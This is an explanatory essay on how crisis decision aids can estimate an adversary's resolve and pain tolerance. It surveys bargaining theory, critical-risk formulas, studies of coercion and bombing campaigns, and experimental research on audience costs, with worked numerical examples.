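# How AI decision aids should estimate an adversary's resolve and pain tolerance

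## What is an adversary's resolve, and why can it not be observed?

In international politics, resolve is an actor's willingness to stand firm or keep fighting despite the costs and the temptation to back down. Political scientists use it to explain why weak states sometimes outlast strong ones and why some threats work while others fail. Leaders need to estimate an opponent's resolve whenever they threaten, blockade or negotiate, because the result depends partly on how long the other side will hold out. But resolve is not directly observable and the other side's breaking point is hard to work out, according to SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk that the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer gave in a series for US Strategic Command.

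A crisis decision aid is software that gives analysts or leaders assessments or options but does not decide. Governments want one because they have to tell serious threats from noise, a problem that Perkovich (2026) describes for nuclear threats in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*. An older argument comes from the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) that policymakers who reject explicit models as too simple then make practical decisions with much cruder models that they never spell out.

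### The terms, in one crisis

Suppose two countries claim the same reef and the fish around it. One, the holder, keeps coastguard ships there. The other, the claimant, bans all imports from the holder until the ships leave.

The stakes are the value that each government places on the reef. They include the fish, and may also include pride or worry about the next dispute. Capability is what each side can do: how many ships it has, how badly it can hurt the other's economy, and whether it would win a fight. Endurance is the material ability to keep going. If the holder's foreign reserves can pay for fourteen months of imports, its endurance under the ban is about fourteen months.

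Pain tolerance (some authors say "cost tolerance") is how much loss an actor will accept over an issue before it concedes. The holder's cabinet might put up with six months of lost exports to keep the reef, but no more. Six months would then be its breaking point, long before its money ran out. The same cabinet might accept ruin to keep its main port. In that case, its reserves would run out before it became willing to concede, and the ban would never push it to a breaking point.

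Resolve is the broader willingness to keep the ships where they are, whether that means losing exports or risking war. The claimant can count the ships and make a fair guess at the reserves, but it can't observe the six-month figure, which exists only in the judgement of a few ministers who may not have agreed on it.

### Why nobody can simply ask

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of the effects of this ignorance. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why the two sides fail to agree on one.

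Suppose the reef's catch is worth 1 and both governments know that the holder would win a war over it with probability 0.6. Fearon writes the holder's expected value from war as p − c, where p is its chance of winning, here 0.6, and c is its cost of war relative to the value of what is at stake. If c is 0.1, the holder can expect 0.5 from fighting and refuses any smaller share of the catch. If c is 0.3, it refuses only offers below 0.3. If the claimant offers 0.4, a holder with the higher cost accepts and a holder with the lower cost goes to war. The claimant cannot tell which will happen, because the ships, the odds and the offer are the same in both cases and it cannot observe c.

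If the holder comes to value the reef twice as much while a war would do the same damage, the cost of war relative to the reef's value falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the smallest share the holder will accept rises from 0.3 to 0.45. An offer of 0.4, which would have kept the peace last year, now leads to war. Satellite photographs would not show this change because it is only in how much the holder values the reef.

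The claimant can reason sensibly and still end up fighting. Suppose its own cost of war is 0.1 and its chance of winning is 0.4, so it can expect 0.3 from a war. If it offers the holder 0.5, either kind of holder accepts, and the claimant keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.3, a holder with a high cost of war accepts, leaving the claimant with 0.7, but a holder with a low cost fights. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff whenever the claimant puts the chance of facing a low-cost holder below one half. If only these two kinds of holder are possible, an offer of 0.4 is worse than 0.3, because the low-cost holder still rejects it and the high-cost holder would have accepted less. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, the best demand carries some chance of war if the side making it does not fear the costs of war too much.

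The two governments never disagreed about who would win. A good count of the enemy's forces helps to estimate p but is little help in estimating c. The two are not fully separate, though, because Fearon includes a population's willingness to fight a long war among the hidden facts that affect the odds of winning.

Fearon argues that the claimant cannot learn the holder's resolve just by asking, because the holder has private information, meaning knowledge about its own capabilities and resolve that the claimant lacks, and reasons to misrepresent it. If the claimant made smaller demands of any holder that declared the reef vital, every holder would declare it vital, including one that would give up the reef within a week, and the claimant would learn nothing from the declaration.

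On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that St. Petersburg would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. In Fearon's account, the warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Berlin supported Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have realized that a stronger warning was needed until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

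A government may hide strength too. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought that they would almost certainly beat Japan and that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it struck at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. Fearon points out that announcing how good its army had become would not have helped Japan, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

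A costly signal can carry information about resolve because it is an act or statement that an irresolute actor would find too burdensome to imitate. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances, as well as making public commitments that a leader would be punished at home for breaking (audience costs). Such signals often separate resolute governments from bluffers because they create a real danger of war, so a government may make war more likely by trying to show that it would fight.

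*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) presents a later model in which words alone can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. In Fearon's simple model, a threatened state can only acquiesce or fight. In Trager's, a state that comes to see another as hostile can also build arms, change its alliances or strike first, so a hostile statement has consequences for whoever makes it. An analyst should therefore discount an opponent's words but not ignore them.

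Hidden information is only one of Fearon's two main explanations for war. The other is the commitment problem, in which two governments may know each other's resolve exactly and still fight because one of them would have reason to break any deal they made. Even a perfect estimate of resolve would not prevent those wars.

### Critical risk

Many definitions of resolve are based on risk instead of pain. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* includes the political scientist Jonathan Mercer's definition, "the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives." An advantage of this definition is that resolve can be expressed as a number, at least in principle.

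The number is a threshold. Ellsberg called one such threshold the "critical risk", meaning the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between launching a nuclear first strike and waiting. The same reasoning also applies to a government choosing between standing firm and conceding. Powell (2003) derives the formula for that choice in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, and refers readers to Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) for a longer discussion of resolve.

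In the reef example, the holder might value winning at 1, conceding at 0 and a war at −3. If the holder stands firm, there is a chance r that the claimant does too, in which case they fight. Standing firm therefore has an expected value of 1 × (1 − r) − 3 × r, or 1 − 4r, for the holder. This is better than conceding only if r is below 25 percent.

Powell's general formula for this threshold is (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff for winning, s the loss from conceding and d the loss from disaster, which here is war. The numbers above give (1 + 0)/(1 + 3), or 25 percent again. If winning is worth 2, the threshold rises to 40 percent. If winning is still worth 1 but conceding brings the government a loss of 1, perhaps because voters would punish it, the threshold is 50 percent. If conceding brings no loss but the loss from war triples to 9, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

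Predicting what the holder will do requires knowing both its threshold and its beliefs. If its threshold is 25 percent, it stands firm when it sees a 10 percent chance that the claimant is serious, and it concedes when it sees a 40 percent chance. An analyst who watches it concede might call it irresolute when it had simply found the claimant convincing. Payoffs are no easier to observe than beliefs. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats payoffs and risks as subjective estimates and concludes that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot settle.

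### A crisis as a contest in taking risks

So far r has been a fixed chance that the holder faces once. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1960s books are central to nuclear strategy, pointed out that the parties to a crisis can raise the risk themselves. When two states can destroy each other, a threat to start an all-out war on purpose is hard to believe, but a threat to do something that might get out of hand is easier to believe. Schelling called these "threats that leave something to chance". Each side can raise the shared danger a little at a time until one finds it too high and gives way, unless disaster comes first. Wargamers at the US Naval War College have worked with the same idea, and NDU Press (2016) defines resolve in that setting as a state's willingness to run the risk of disaster.

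Powell treats the contest as an auction in which each side bids the level of risk it will accept. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because the danger stops rising when the first side quits. A government need not be reckless to raise the risk, since it may hate each step and take it only because backing down looks worse.

In Powell's model, a state's behaviour can greatly understate its resolve. In one worked case, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent would accept a 10 percent risk if that were certain to bring victory. But it runs a risk of about 1.5 percent, because pressing harder makes the other side only somewhat more likely to quit. The risk that an adversary has knowingly run so far is therefore a lower limit on its resolve, which may be several times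 higher.

Powell also shows that no crisis occurs when both sides know who is more resolute, because the less resolute side never starts a contest it is sure to lose. If that is right, recorded crises are mostly those in which the balance of resolve was hard to judge. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the actors' expectations determined which cases we observe.

According to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, an online forum for security studies, the historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of July 1914. His objection is a good reason to doubt confident claims about how often wars begin by accident. It matters less for Schelling's contest, which mainly requires leaders to believe that events can slip out of control. Trachtenberg's own study of the Cuban missile crisis, which Powell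 quotes, found that leading officials did think nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start one, and that they accepted some risk of it.

In newer models, resolve is less closely tied to risk-taking. Kenkel and Schram (2024) find that more resolved states broadly take greater risks of escalation. But when resolve also makes a state readier to compete at lower levels of conflict, the more resolved state may choose less risky or less decisive measures. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that the danger of nuclear accident can push a state to use quick, overwhelming force, because a short conflict leaves less time for an accident. Schram suggests that this may be why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. An adversary may therefore hold back despite being very resolved, or use overwhelming force because it worries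 about a long conflict.

### Why winning is not proof of resolve

Resolve cannot be observed beforehand, and if it is inferred afterwards from the outcome alone, it cannot explain that outcome. Kertzer compares two cases. France stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were dead, missing or wounded at Verdun alone. The United States halted its military operations in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in the Battle of Mogadishu. If these decisions are the only evidence that France had resolve and that the United States, in Somalia, did not, then "France stayed because it was resolved" means no more than "France stayed".

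Scholars often use resolve as an explanation. The slides for Kertzer's talk *Resolve in international politics* (2019) list fifteen topics on which they have done so, from deterrence to terrorism. Resolve is a convenient explanation because, once the outcome is known, one can always say that the winner had more of it.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to resolve, because capability and luck affect them too. In Powell's model in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. A resolved state can also lose. According to War on the Rocks, Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would act against Iraq and chose to resist anyway, but Iraq was still defeated.

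Kertzer avoids circularity by measuring resolve separately from the outcome it should explain. In Kertzer's theory, resolve comes from the situation, including the stakes, combined with traits such as patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. Kertzer assessed people's traits in areas of life outside politics, varied the situation in laboratory and survey experiments, and looked at how support for military interventions changed. A second study applied the same approach to interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003. Resolve still mattered, and the traits mattered a good deal. Because a survey respondent's patience differs from that of a government under attack, this is better evidence that resolve can be measured independently than that anyone can do so during a crisis.

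Builders of a decision aid can introduce the same circular reasoning through their training data. If whoever coded the data labeled the winner of each past crisis "resolved", the model will learn to predict winners, and its users will read the output as an estimate of resolve.

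## How far do the stakes of a war explain what a side will bear?

The stakes are the obvious thing to measure when estimating resolve before a war's outcome is known. People will presumably suffer more to keep their own capital than to hold a distant colony, and political scientists have argued for decades that the side with more at stake holds out longer. The evidence partly supports them, but countries with similar stakes have behaved very differently.

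### The side with more to lose

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, considered a country's willingness to bear losses alongside its ability to inflict them. An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose an outside power loses 1,000 soldiers a year fighting a guerrilla movement and will accept 8,000 deaths before it leaves. The guerrillas lose 10,000 fighters a year and will accept 100,000 deaths. The outside power reaches its limit after eight years, while the guerrillas would reach theirs after ten. The guerrillas win even though they lose ten people for every soldier they kill, because they will tolerate more than twelve times as many deaths.

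Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, offers an explanation for such a gap. Mack looked at wars after 1945, including those in Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus and Aden, in which local movements got what they wanted from much stronger industrial states. The insurgents could not invade France or Britain, whose troops already occupied the insurgents' own country. The war was therefore "total" for the insurgents but "limited" for the outside power.

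A limited war competes with a government's other priorities. As it drags on, it may bring higher taxes or conscription, and the people who bear these burdens start to ask why they should. Mack separates the direct losses of war, such as dead soldiers and destroyed equipment, from the political divisions those losses cause at home. Insurgents gain strategically from the losses only if the divisions follow. The French forces destroyed at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 were only 3 percent of those in Indochina, but the defeat made it politically impossible for the French government to send more. In Algeria, France eventually deployed 400,000 men and broke up the rebels' network in the capital, but gave up the war within four years. In both wars, France lost its resolve while it still had plenty of endurance.

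Mack's measure of stakes has a big advantage over inferring resolve from a war's results, because an analyst can tell before the war starts whether each side can invade the other.

However, Mack's main cases are wars that the insurgents won. Mack notes that European armies quickly crushed the peoples they conquered in the late nineteenth century, though those peoples also faced occupation. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, then lost it with nearly 200,000 troops there. The threat of foreign rule can't explain both results. Mack argues that the later movements succeeded because they refused to fight on the enemy's terms and persuaded their followers that a long war would end in victory. In much of Nazi-occupied Europe, by contrast, most people thought surrender was better than resistance until the war seemed to be turning. How much people will bear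 seems to depend on whether they think resistance can work, as well as on what they would lose.

It is also hard to say what a whole country has at stake. Portugal, the weakest of the colonial powers, was still fighting in Africa after richer empires had left. Part of its elite believed in a Portuguese Africa, while younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew this would require ending the war. Mack argues that it makes little difference whether a government is right that vital interests are at risk. In the long run, the important factors are what the war's opponents think is at stake and how much political influence they have.

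### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan studied war aims in 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War, according to the University of Georgia's *Power play*. In each, the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. She placed each aim on a scale from brute force to coercion. She also recorded whether the target was a state, a guerrilla movement or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally.

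The distinction between the two kinds of aim goes back to Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, which separates using strength to overcome an enemy from hurting an enemy until it gives in. Brute force depends on the enemy's strength, whereas coercion exploits its wants and fears. An army can drive another army off an island without anyone's consent, but a government will stop arming rebels only if it decides to. The defender's pain tolerance therefore matters much more when the attacker needs its cooperation.

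Sullivan's results fit this. Her 2008 article, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, found that major powers' interventions lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 percent of the time when brute force could achieve the aim. When the aim depended on the target's compliance, they lasted 36 months on average and fewer than half achieved their main political objective. Sullivan and Michael Koch later studied 126 wars. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that great powers almost always succeeded at tasks such as overthrowing a government or defending an ally, but less than a third of the time when they tried to impose their politics. The two studies cover many of the same wars, so the second is only partly a new test.

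Sullivan attributes this to uncertainty about how heavy the attacker's losses will be. A general who knows the size of the enemy's army can reasonably estimate the losses involved in destroying it. Estimating the losses involved in changing a government's mind requires knowing how much that government will bear. Attackers who need compliance are therefore more likely to suffer far greater losses than they planned for.

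Her model was right in 80 percent of conflicts. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. The 80 percent should be compared with how often strong states win anyway. If they won 60 percent of these wars, predicting victory every time would be right 60 percent of the time. Strong states also chose which wars to enter, presumably favouring ones they expected to win, so the success rates may not apply to a war that a more cautious government would have avoided. And the model predicts whether the stronger side gets what it wants, not when the weaker side will break, and the stronger side may fail simply because it tires first.

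### Why similar stakes produce different behaviour

One reason the stakes don't fully explain what a side will bear, according to Kertzer's theory, is that resolve depends on personal traits as well as the situation. The situation sets the costs of fighting and of backing down, including damage to a country's reputation, but people weigh those costs differently. Someone who cares little about the future will give more weight to this month's casualties than to a loss of reputation that might matter in ten years.

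Kertzer (2017), in *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, tested part of this theory in an experiment on public support for military intervention. Of 317 participants, 220 initially supported intervening and 97 opposed it. Kertzer varied the scenario and used a Cox model to analyse how long participants held on before choosing to "cut and run". The model estimates how each factor changes the rate of quitting among people who have not yet quit. It can also use data from people who never quit, whose breaking points are censored, meaning they are known only to lie beyond the end of the experiment.

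The supplementary appendix to *Resolve, Time, and Risk* gives estimates for the 289 participants in the analysis that included personal traits. Casualties raised the rate of quitting by about 25 percent, and the prospect of reputational damage from backing down lowered it by about 21 percent. The rate was 64 percent lower for people who value the future as much as the present than for people with no concern for the future, but few people differ that much in patience. By the same estimate, a difference of one tenth on this scale lowers the rate by about 10 percent, less than the effect of either casualties or reputational damage.

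The rate of quitting first rose with risk aversion and then fell, so a tool that always predicted that more cautious people would quit sooner would be wrong about some of them. All of these estimates are imprecise. The 90 percent interval for casualties runs from almost no effect to an increase of 56 percent, and the interval for patience from a reduction of 13 percent to one of 85 percent. When Kertzer added demographic information, a one-unit difference in party identification multiplied the rate of quitting by about 3.7, more than any change to the scenario did. An analyst is also much more likely to know a politician's party than to have a measure of the politician's patience.

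In a study of great-power interventions in the 2016 book *Resolve in International Politics*, Kertzer used a Boolean statistical framework to estimate how situations and traits interact. Such a framework can represent an outcome that requires two conditions at once, while an ordinary model might just add their effects. Suppose that standing firm requires both high enough stakes and a steady enough leader. If the chance that the stakes are high enough rises from 50 to 90 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of being steady enough goes from a 40 to a 72 percent chance of standing firm. A leader with a 20 percent chance of being steady enough goes only from 10 to 18 percent. Kertzer concluded that resolve depends on this kind of combination.

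The experiments on the public may not apply to leaders. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. This makes the experiments better evidence about leaders. But ministers' survey answers may still differ from their decisions about whether to send more soldiers to die.

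### What bombing campaigns show about punishment

If stakes limited what people would bear in a simple way, an attacker could find the limit by hurting them more. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, studied more than thirty air campaigns and argued that this rarely works with conventional bombs. Pape writes the value of continued resistance as:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

Here B is the benefit of resisting and p(B) the chance of getting it, while C is the cost of resisting and p(C) the chance of suffering it. The target concedes when R falls below zero. Suppose B is 100, p(B) is 60 percent, C is 40 and p(C) is 90 percent. R is then 60 − 36, or 24, and the target keeps fighting. The attacker can make it concede by doubling C, which lowers R to −12, or by defeating enough of the target's forces to cut p(B) to 30 percent, which lowers R to −6. Pape calls the first approach punishment and the second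 denial.

Now suppose the target is defending its homeland and B is 500. The attacker would have to make the costs more than eight times higher before the target conceded. Denial becomes harder too, because the target's chance of success would have to fall to about 7 percent. Pape argues that bombing civilians seldom causes enough pain to outweigh stakes like these, while attacks on a country's military strategy can convince its leaders that they have no chance of success.

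*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) tested a similar claim on all attempts at coercion through air power from 1917 to 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 53 cases, of which 19 (36 percent) were successes. Like Pape, Horowitz and Reiter found that attempts were more likely to succeed when they exploited military weaknesses, and that the vulnerability of civilians made no clear difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, which makes sense if the people deciding whether to concede would lose their jobs by doing so.

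With only 53 cases, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Many campaigns also combined punishment with denial, so scholars disagree about which one worked. Pape attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to its military vulnerability, although the country had suffered both firebombing and two nuclear attacks. The air-power strategist John Warden objected to Pape's method, arguing that stealth aircraft and precision weapons make the older campaigns a poor guide to newer ones. He may be right that air forces can now destroy their targets more easily, but it's less clear why better aim would make a population more willing to give in.

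A failed bombing campaign is also weak evidence about a target's pain tolerance in general. The target may have had a fairly low tolerance but held out because meeting the demand would have been worse than the bombing. The same government might have accepted a smaller demand after a week.

### Stakes change once the fighting starts

In 1950, the Truman administration entered the Korean War with the limited aim of securing South Korea, then decided to invade the North. *Why America Loses Wars* (Stoker 2019) treats this as a change of political aim that altered the whole war and affected China, which chose to intervene. An estimate of China's willingness to fight made while the Americans were only defending the South would have been out of date as soon as the aim changed, because the American decision itself changed how willing China was to fight.

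A defender's aims can also grow. By the time France offered the Algerian rebels some of their original political demands, they wanted far more. Repression had won them the mass support they had failed to build themselves. Punishment may therefore raise a side's stakes as well as its losses, and an analyst who counts only the losses will expect a concession too soon.

Past losses have a less predictable effect. Leaders may feel that giving up would make earlier deaths pointless, even though on a strict calculation those deaths should not matter, because continuing the war will not bring back the dead. People facing a certain loss also often prefer to gamble. Someone might refuse to accept a loss of 100 and choose an even chance of losing 220 or nothing, although the gamble loses 110 on average. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, ran three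 large group experiments on biases of this kind and found that groups were just as susceptible as individuals. A cabinet discussion may therefore do little to correct a leader's urge to gamble. In Mack's cases, though, mounting losses eventually turned people in the outside power against the war. A tool should therefore allow for the possibility that casualties could either make a government more stubborn or bring it closer to quitting.

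Leaders also have personal stakes. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some leaders keep fighting a losing war because they expect severe punishment even after a modest defeat. Suppose a leader would be overthrown and killed after either a bad settlement or a total defeat, and would survive only by winning. Even a 10 percent chance of victory is then a reason to continue, although the country would be much better off with the settlement. Worse news from the front may not make peace more attractive to such a leader.

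A change of leader sometimes changes a side's stakes in a war. Soon after fighting broke out in Algeria, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that "the only negotiation is war". Seven and a half years later, Charles de Gaulle granted the rebels all their initial demands, with the support of most French voters.

### What an analyst can observe in advance

An analyst can see several indicators of stakes before a crisis or early in it, including whether a demand threatens the target's territory or its leaders' hold on power, whether the attacker could simply take what it wants, and whether each side can reach the other's homeland. Budgets and mobilisation show how much a government is giving up for the dispute. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, by Mack's figures, the United States had less than a quarter of one percent of its population there, a sign of a limited war.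 The fate of earlier leaders who conceded may suggest what the current one fears. It is much harder to observe what a cabinet would privately settle for, or how its members weigh losses today against losses in ten years.

Sullivan's figures give a rough idea of how much the observable part explains. One way to measure this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome (0 or 1); lower is better. Suppose brute-force and compliance aims are equally common and succeed 75 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. A forecaster who ignores the aim and always gives the average, 62.5 percent, scores 0.234. One who knows the aim scores 0.219, only about 7 percent better.

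Sullivan and Koch's sharper contrast makes knowing the aim more useful. It improves the score by about 40 percent if "almost all" means 95 percent and "not even a third" means 33 percent. The difference between 7 and 40 percent comes largely from where the researchers draw the line between types of aim. It is therefore important to record an aim before the war ends, because a coder who knows that a war failed may be more inclined to call its aim ambitious.

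Even the better figure leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it concerns who succeeds, which is easier to predict than the month a government will concede. Given only the stakes, a tool can reasonably predict that a government defending its own survival will probably bear more than one defending a distant interest. It has no good basis for estimating how many casualties either would bear or when either would concede.

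## Do public threats reveal resolve?

If the stakes give only a rough idea of how long an opponent will hold out, its public statements may improve the estimate. An irresolute leader can talk just as tough as a resolved one, but a public threat might still be evidence of resolve if backing down from it brings an audience cost, a political penalty at home.

### How a public confrontation commits a leader

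*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation has lasted, the more a leader loses by backing down.

The holder of the disputed reef had a critical risk of 25 percent, with winning worth 1, conceding 0 and war −3. Suppose the prime minister promises on television to keep the ships where they are, and the political damage at home from withdrawing them grows by 0.25 each week of the standoff. After four weeks, conceding is worth −1 and the critical risk is 50 percent. After eight weeks, it is 75 percent. After twelve weeks, conceding is as bad as war, and beyond that point the prime minister would rather fight than withdraw, although the reef is worth no more than before.

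The claimant does not know whether it faces this holder or one that values war at −1 and would reach the same point in four weeks. It learns by waiting, because a leader who dreads war has reason to quit early, while quitting would still do little damage. The longer the holder stays, the more likely it is to be willing to fight. The holder learns about the claimant in the same way. If one side clearly passes its point of no return first, the other should give way. If both pass theirs before either has learned enough, they fight, possibly over a reef that neither thought worth a war when the crisis began.

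In Fearon's model, public measures of military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis starts, because both governments took them into account when they entered it. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected this to help democracies, although some autocrats also face audiences that can remove them.

Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that the theory contains two mechanisms. A leader's willingness to risk punishment at home is evidence of resolve the leader already had. But a threat can also create resolve by locking in a leader who was not willing to fight beforehand. In that case, an analyst who had called the opponent irresolute a month earlier may have been right at the time.

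### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by doing something that brings a penalty only if they back down, such as making a public promise. Or they can sink costs by spending resources immediately, for example by mobilising troops.

Suppose that keeping the prize is worth 1 to the holder, and that the claimant drops its claim 60 percent of the time after a convincing signal and presses on otherwise. An irresolute holder, which would withdraw if pressed, can expect 0.6 from bluffing. A sunk cost deters the bluff only if it is at least 0.6, and a resolved holder has to bear the same cost. A penalty for backing down can deter the bluff without burdening the resolved holder, which never backs down. If the penalty is 1.5, the bluffer expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, and any larger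 penalty makes the expected payoff negative.

Tying hands also makes war more likely. The bluffer above would withdraw when pressed because it values war at −3. A holder that valued war at −1 would rather fight than suffer a penalty of 1.5. It would make the threat because the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.2. Four times in ten, the threat would lead to a war that the holder could have avoided by keeping quiet.

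In Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either type of signal when both sides play their best strategies, and they do better on average by tying hands, despite the greater risk of war. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that a government pays for mobilisation whatever happens and also improves its chance of winning. If extra ships raise its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.7, it can expect more from a war and may demand more. Slantchev shows that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects, so a satellite photograph of troops at a border doesn't prove resolve either.

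### What a threat should do to an estimate

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an opponent is resolved at 40 percent. The opponent then makes the kind of public threat that resolved leaders make 80 percent of the time. The new estimate depends on how often irresolute leaders make such threats too.

Among 100 such opponents, 40 would be resolved, and 32 of those would make the threat. If irresolute opponents make it 10 percent of the time, 6 of the other 60 would also make it. Resolved opponents would then account for 32 of the 38 threats, so the estimate would rise from 40 percent to 84 percent. If irresolute opponents make the threat half the time, 30 of them would make it. Resolved opponents would then account for 32 of the 62 threats, and the estimate would rise to only 52 percent.

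The aid should also update its estimate when a leader makes no threat. In the first case, 8 of the 62 leaders who make no threat are resolved, so the estimated probability of resolve should fall to 13 percent.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the bluff rate, meaning how often irresolute leaders make the threat. An analyst who thinks that bluff rates of 10 and 50 percent are equally likely should use the average, 30 percent, which gives an estimate of 64 percent. Audience costs should lower the bluff rate, because leaders have less reason to bluff when they expect voters to punish them for it.

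### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that public threats can reveal resolve, using survey experiments. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out. In another, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Roughly half of respondents disapproved in the second version, compared with a third in the first, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Tomz found these audience costs, the disapproval leaders face for backing down, under a wide range of conditions, and they grew with the level of escalation.

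In this comparison, though, respondents could disapprove of the president who bluffed both for being inconsistent and for threatening a war that some of them never wanted. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the punishment for inconsistency from the punishment for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

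Suppose a president who bluffs ends up with approval 15 points lower than one who stays out, losing 6 points for the belligerence of the threat and 9 for backing down. Presidents lose the 6 points whether or not they follow through, so those points work like a sunk cost. Only the 9 points give them a reason to follow through. The split depends on the leader's supporters, since hawks are less likely than doves to mind the threat itself.

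A president who has made a threat can no longer quietly stay out and must choose between backing down and fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, compared these options in two large experiments. They found that backing down can leave approval so much lower than fighting would that, in some circumstances, a president would be sure to prefer a war the country would not win. Approval fell less when the president backed down from a vague threat than from a specific one.

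Researchers still disagree about why people disapprove of leaders who back down. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), researchers summarise their own study, which attributes the loss of approval to a belief that the leader is incompetent and finds that earlier work overestimated audience costs. If that is right, a leader who can make a retreat look competent should avoid much of the disapproval.

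If people simply disliked inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues, in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), found that they did, though less severely than when a leader backed out of a threat. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment with new respondents in 2021 and found a penalty only for backing out. Many experiments have now found that penalty, but the evidence for a general dislike of inconsistency looks much weaker.

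All of these experiments measure an immediate reaction to a short, invented story. A real leader has weeks to explain a retreat and may not face voters for years.

### What leaders did in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's words, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played a minor part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything, so it is difficult to tell anger at a bluff from anger at a weak policy.

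They also found that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they cannot back down. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than threats of particular military action. A leader who makes a vague threat can later say that it did not cover what the opponent did, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget was the promised response.

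The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, he found no evidence of audience costs in them.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) extends the argument well beyond speeches. He argues that governments avoid tying their hands because it could drag them into the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which makes a commitment more believable while leaving them free to stay out. By Reiter's account, all alliances since 1945 include language flexible enough to let members decide whether to fight. He allows for exceptions, such as President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. But if Reiter is broadly right, leaders have mostly ignored Fearon's conclusion that tying hands serves them better.

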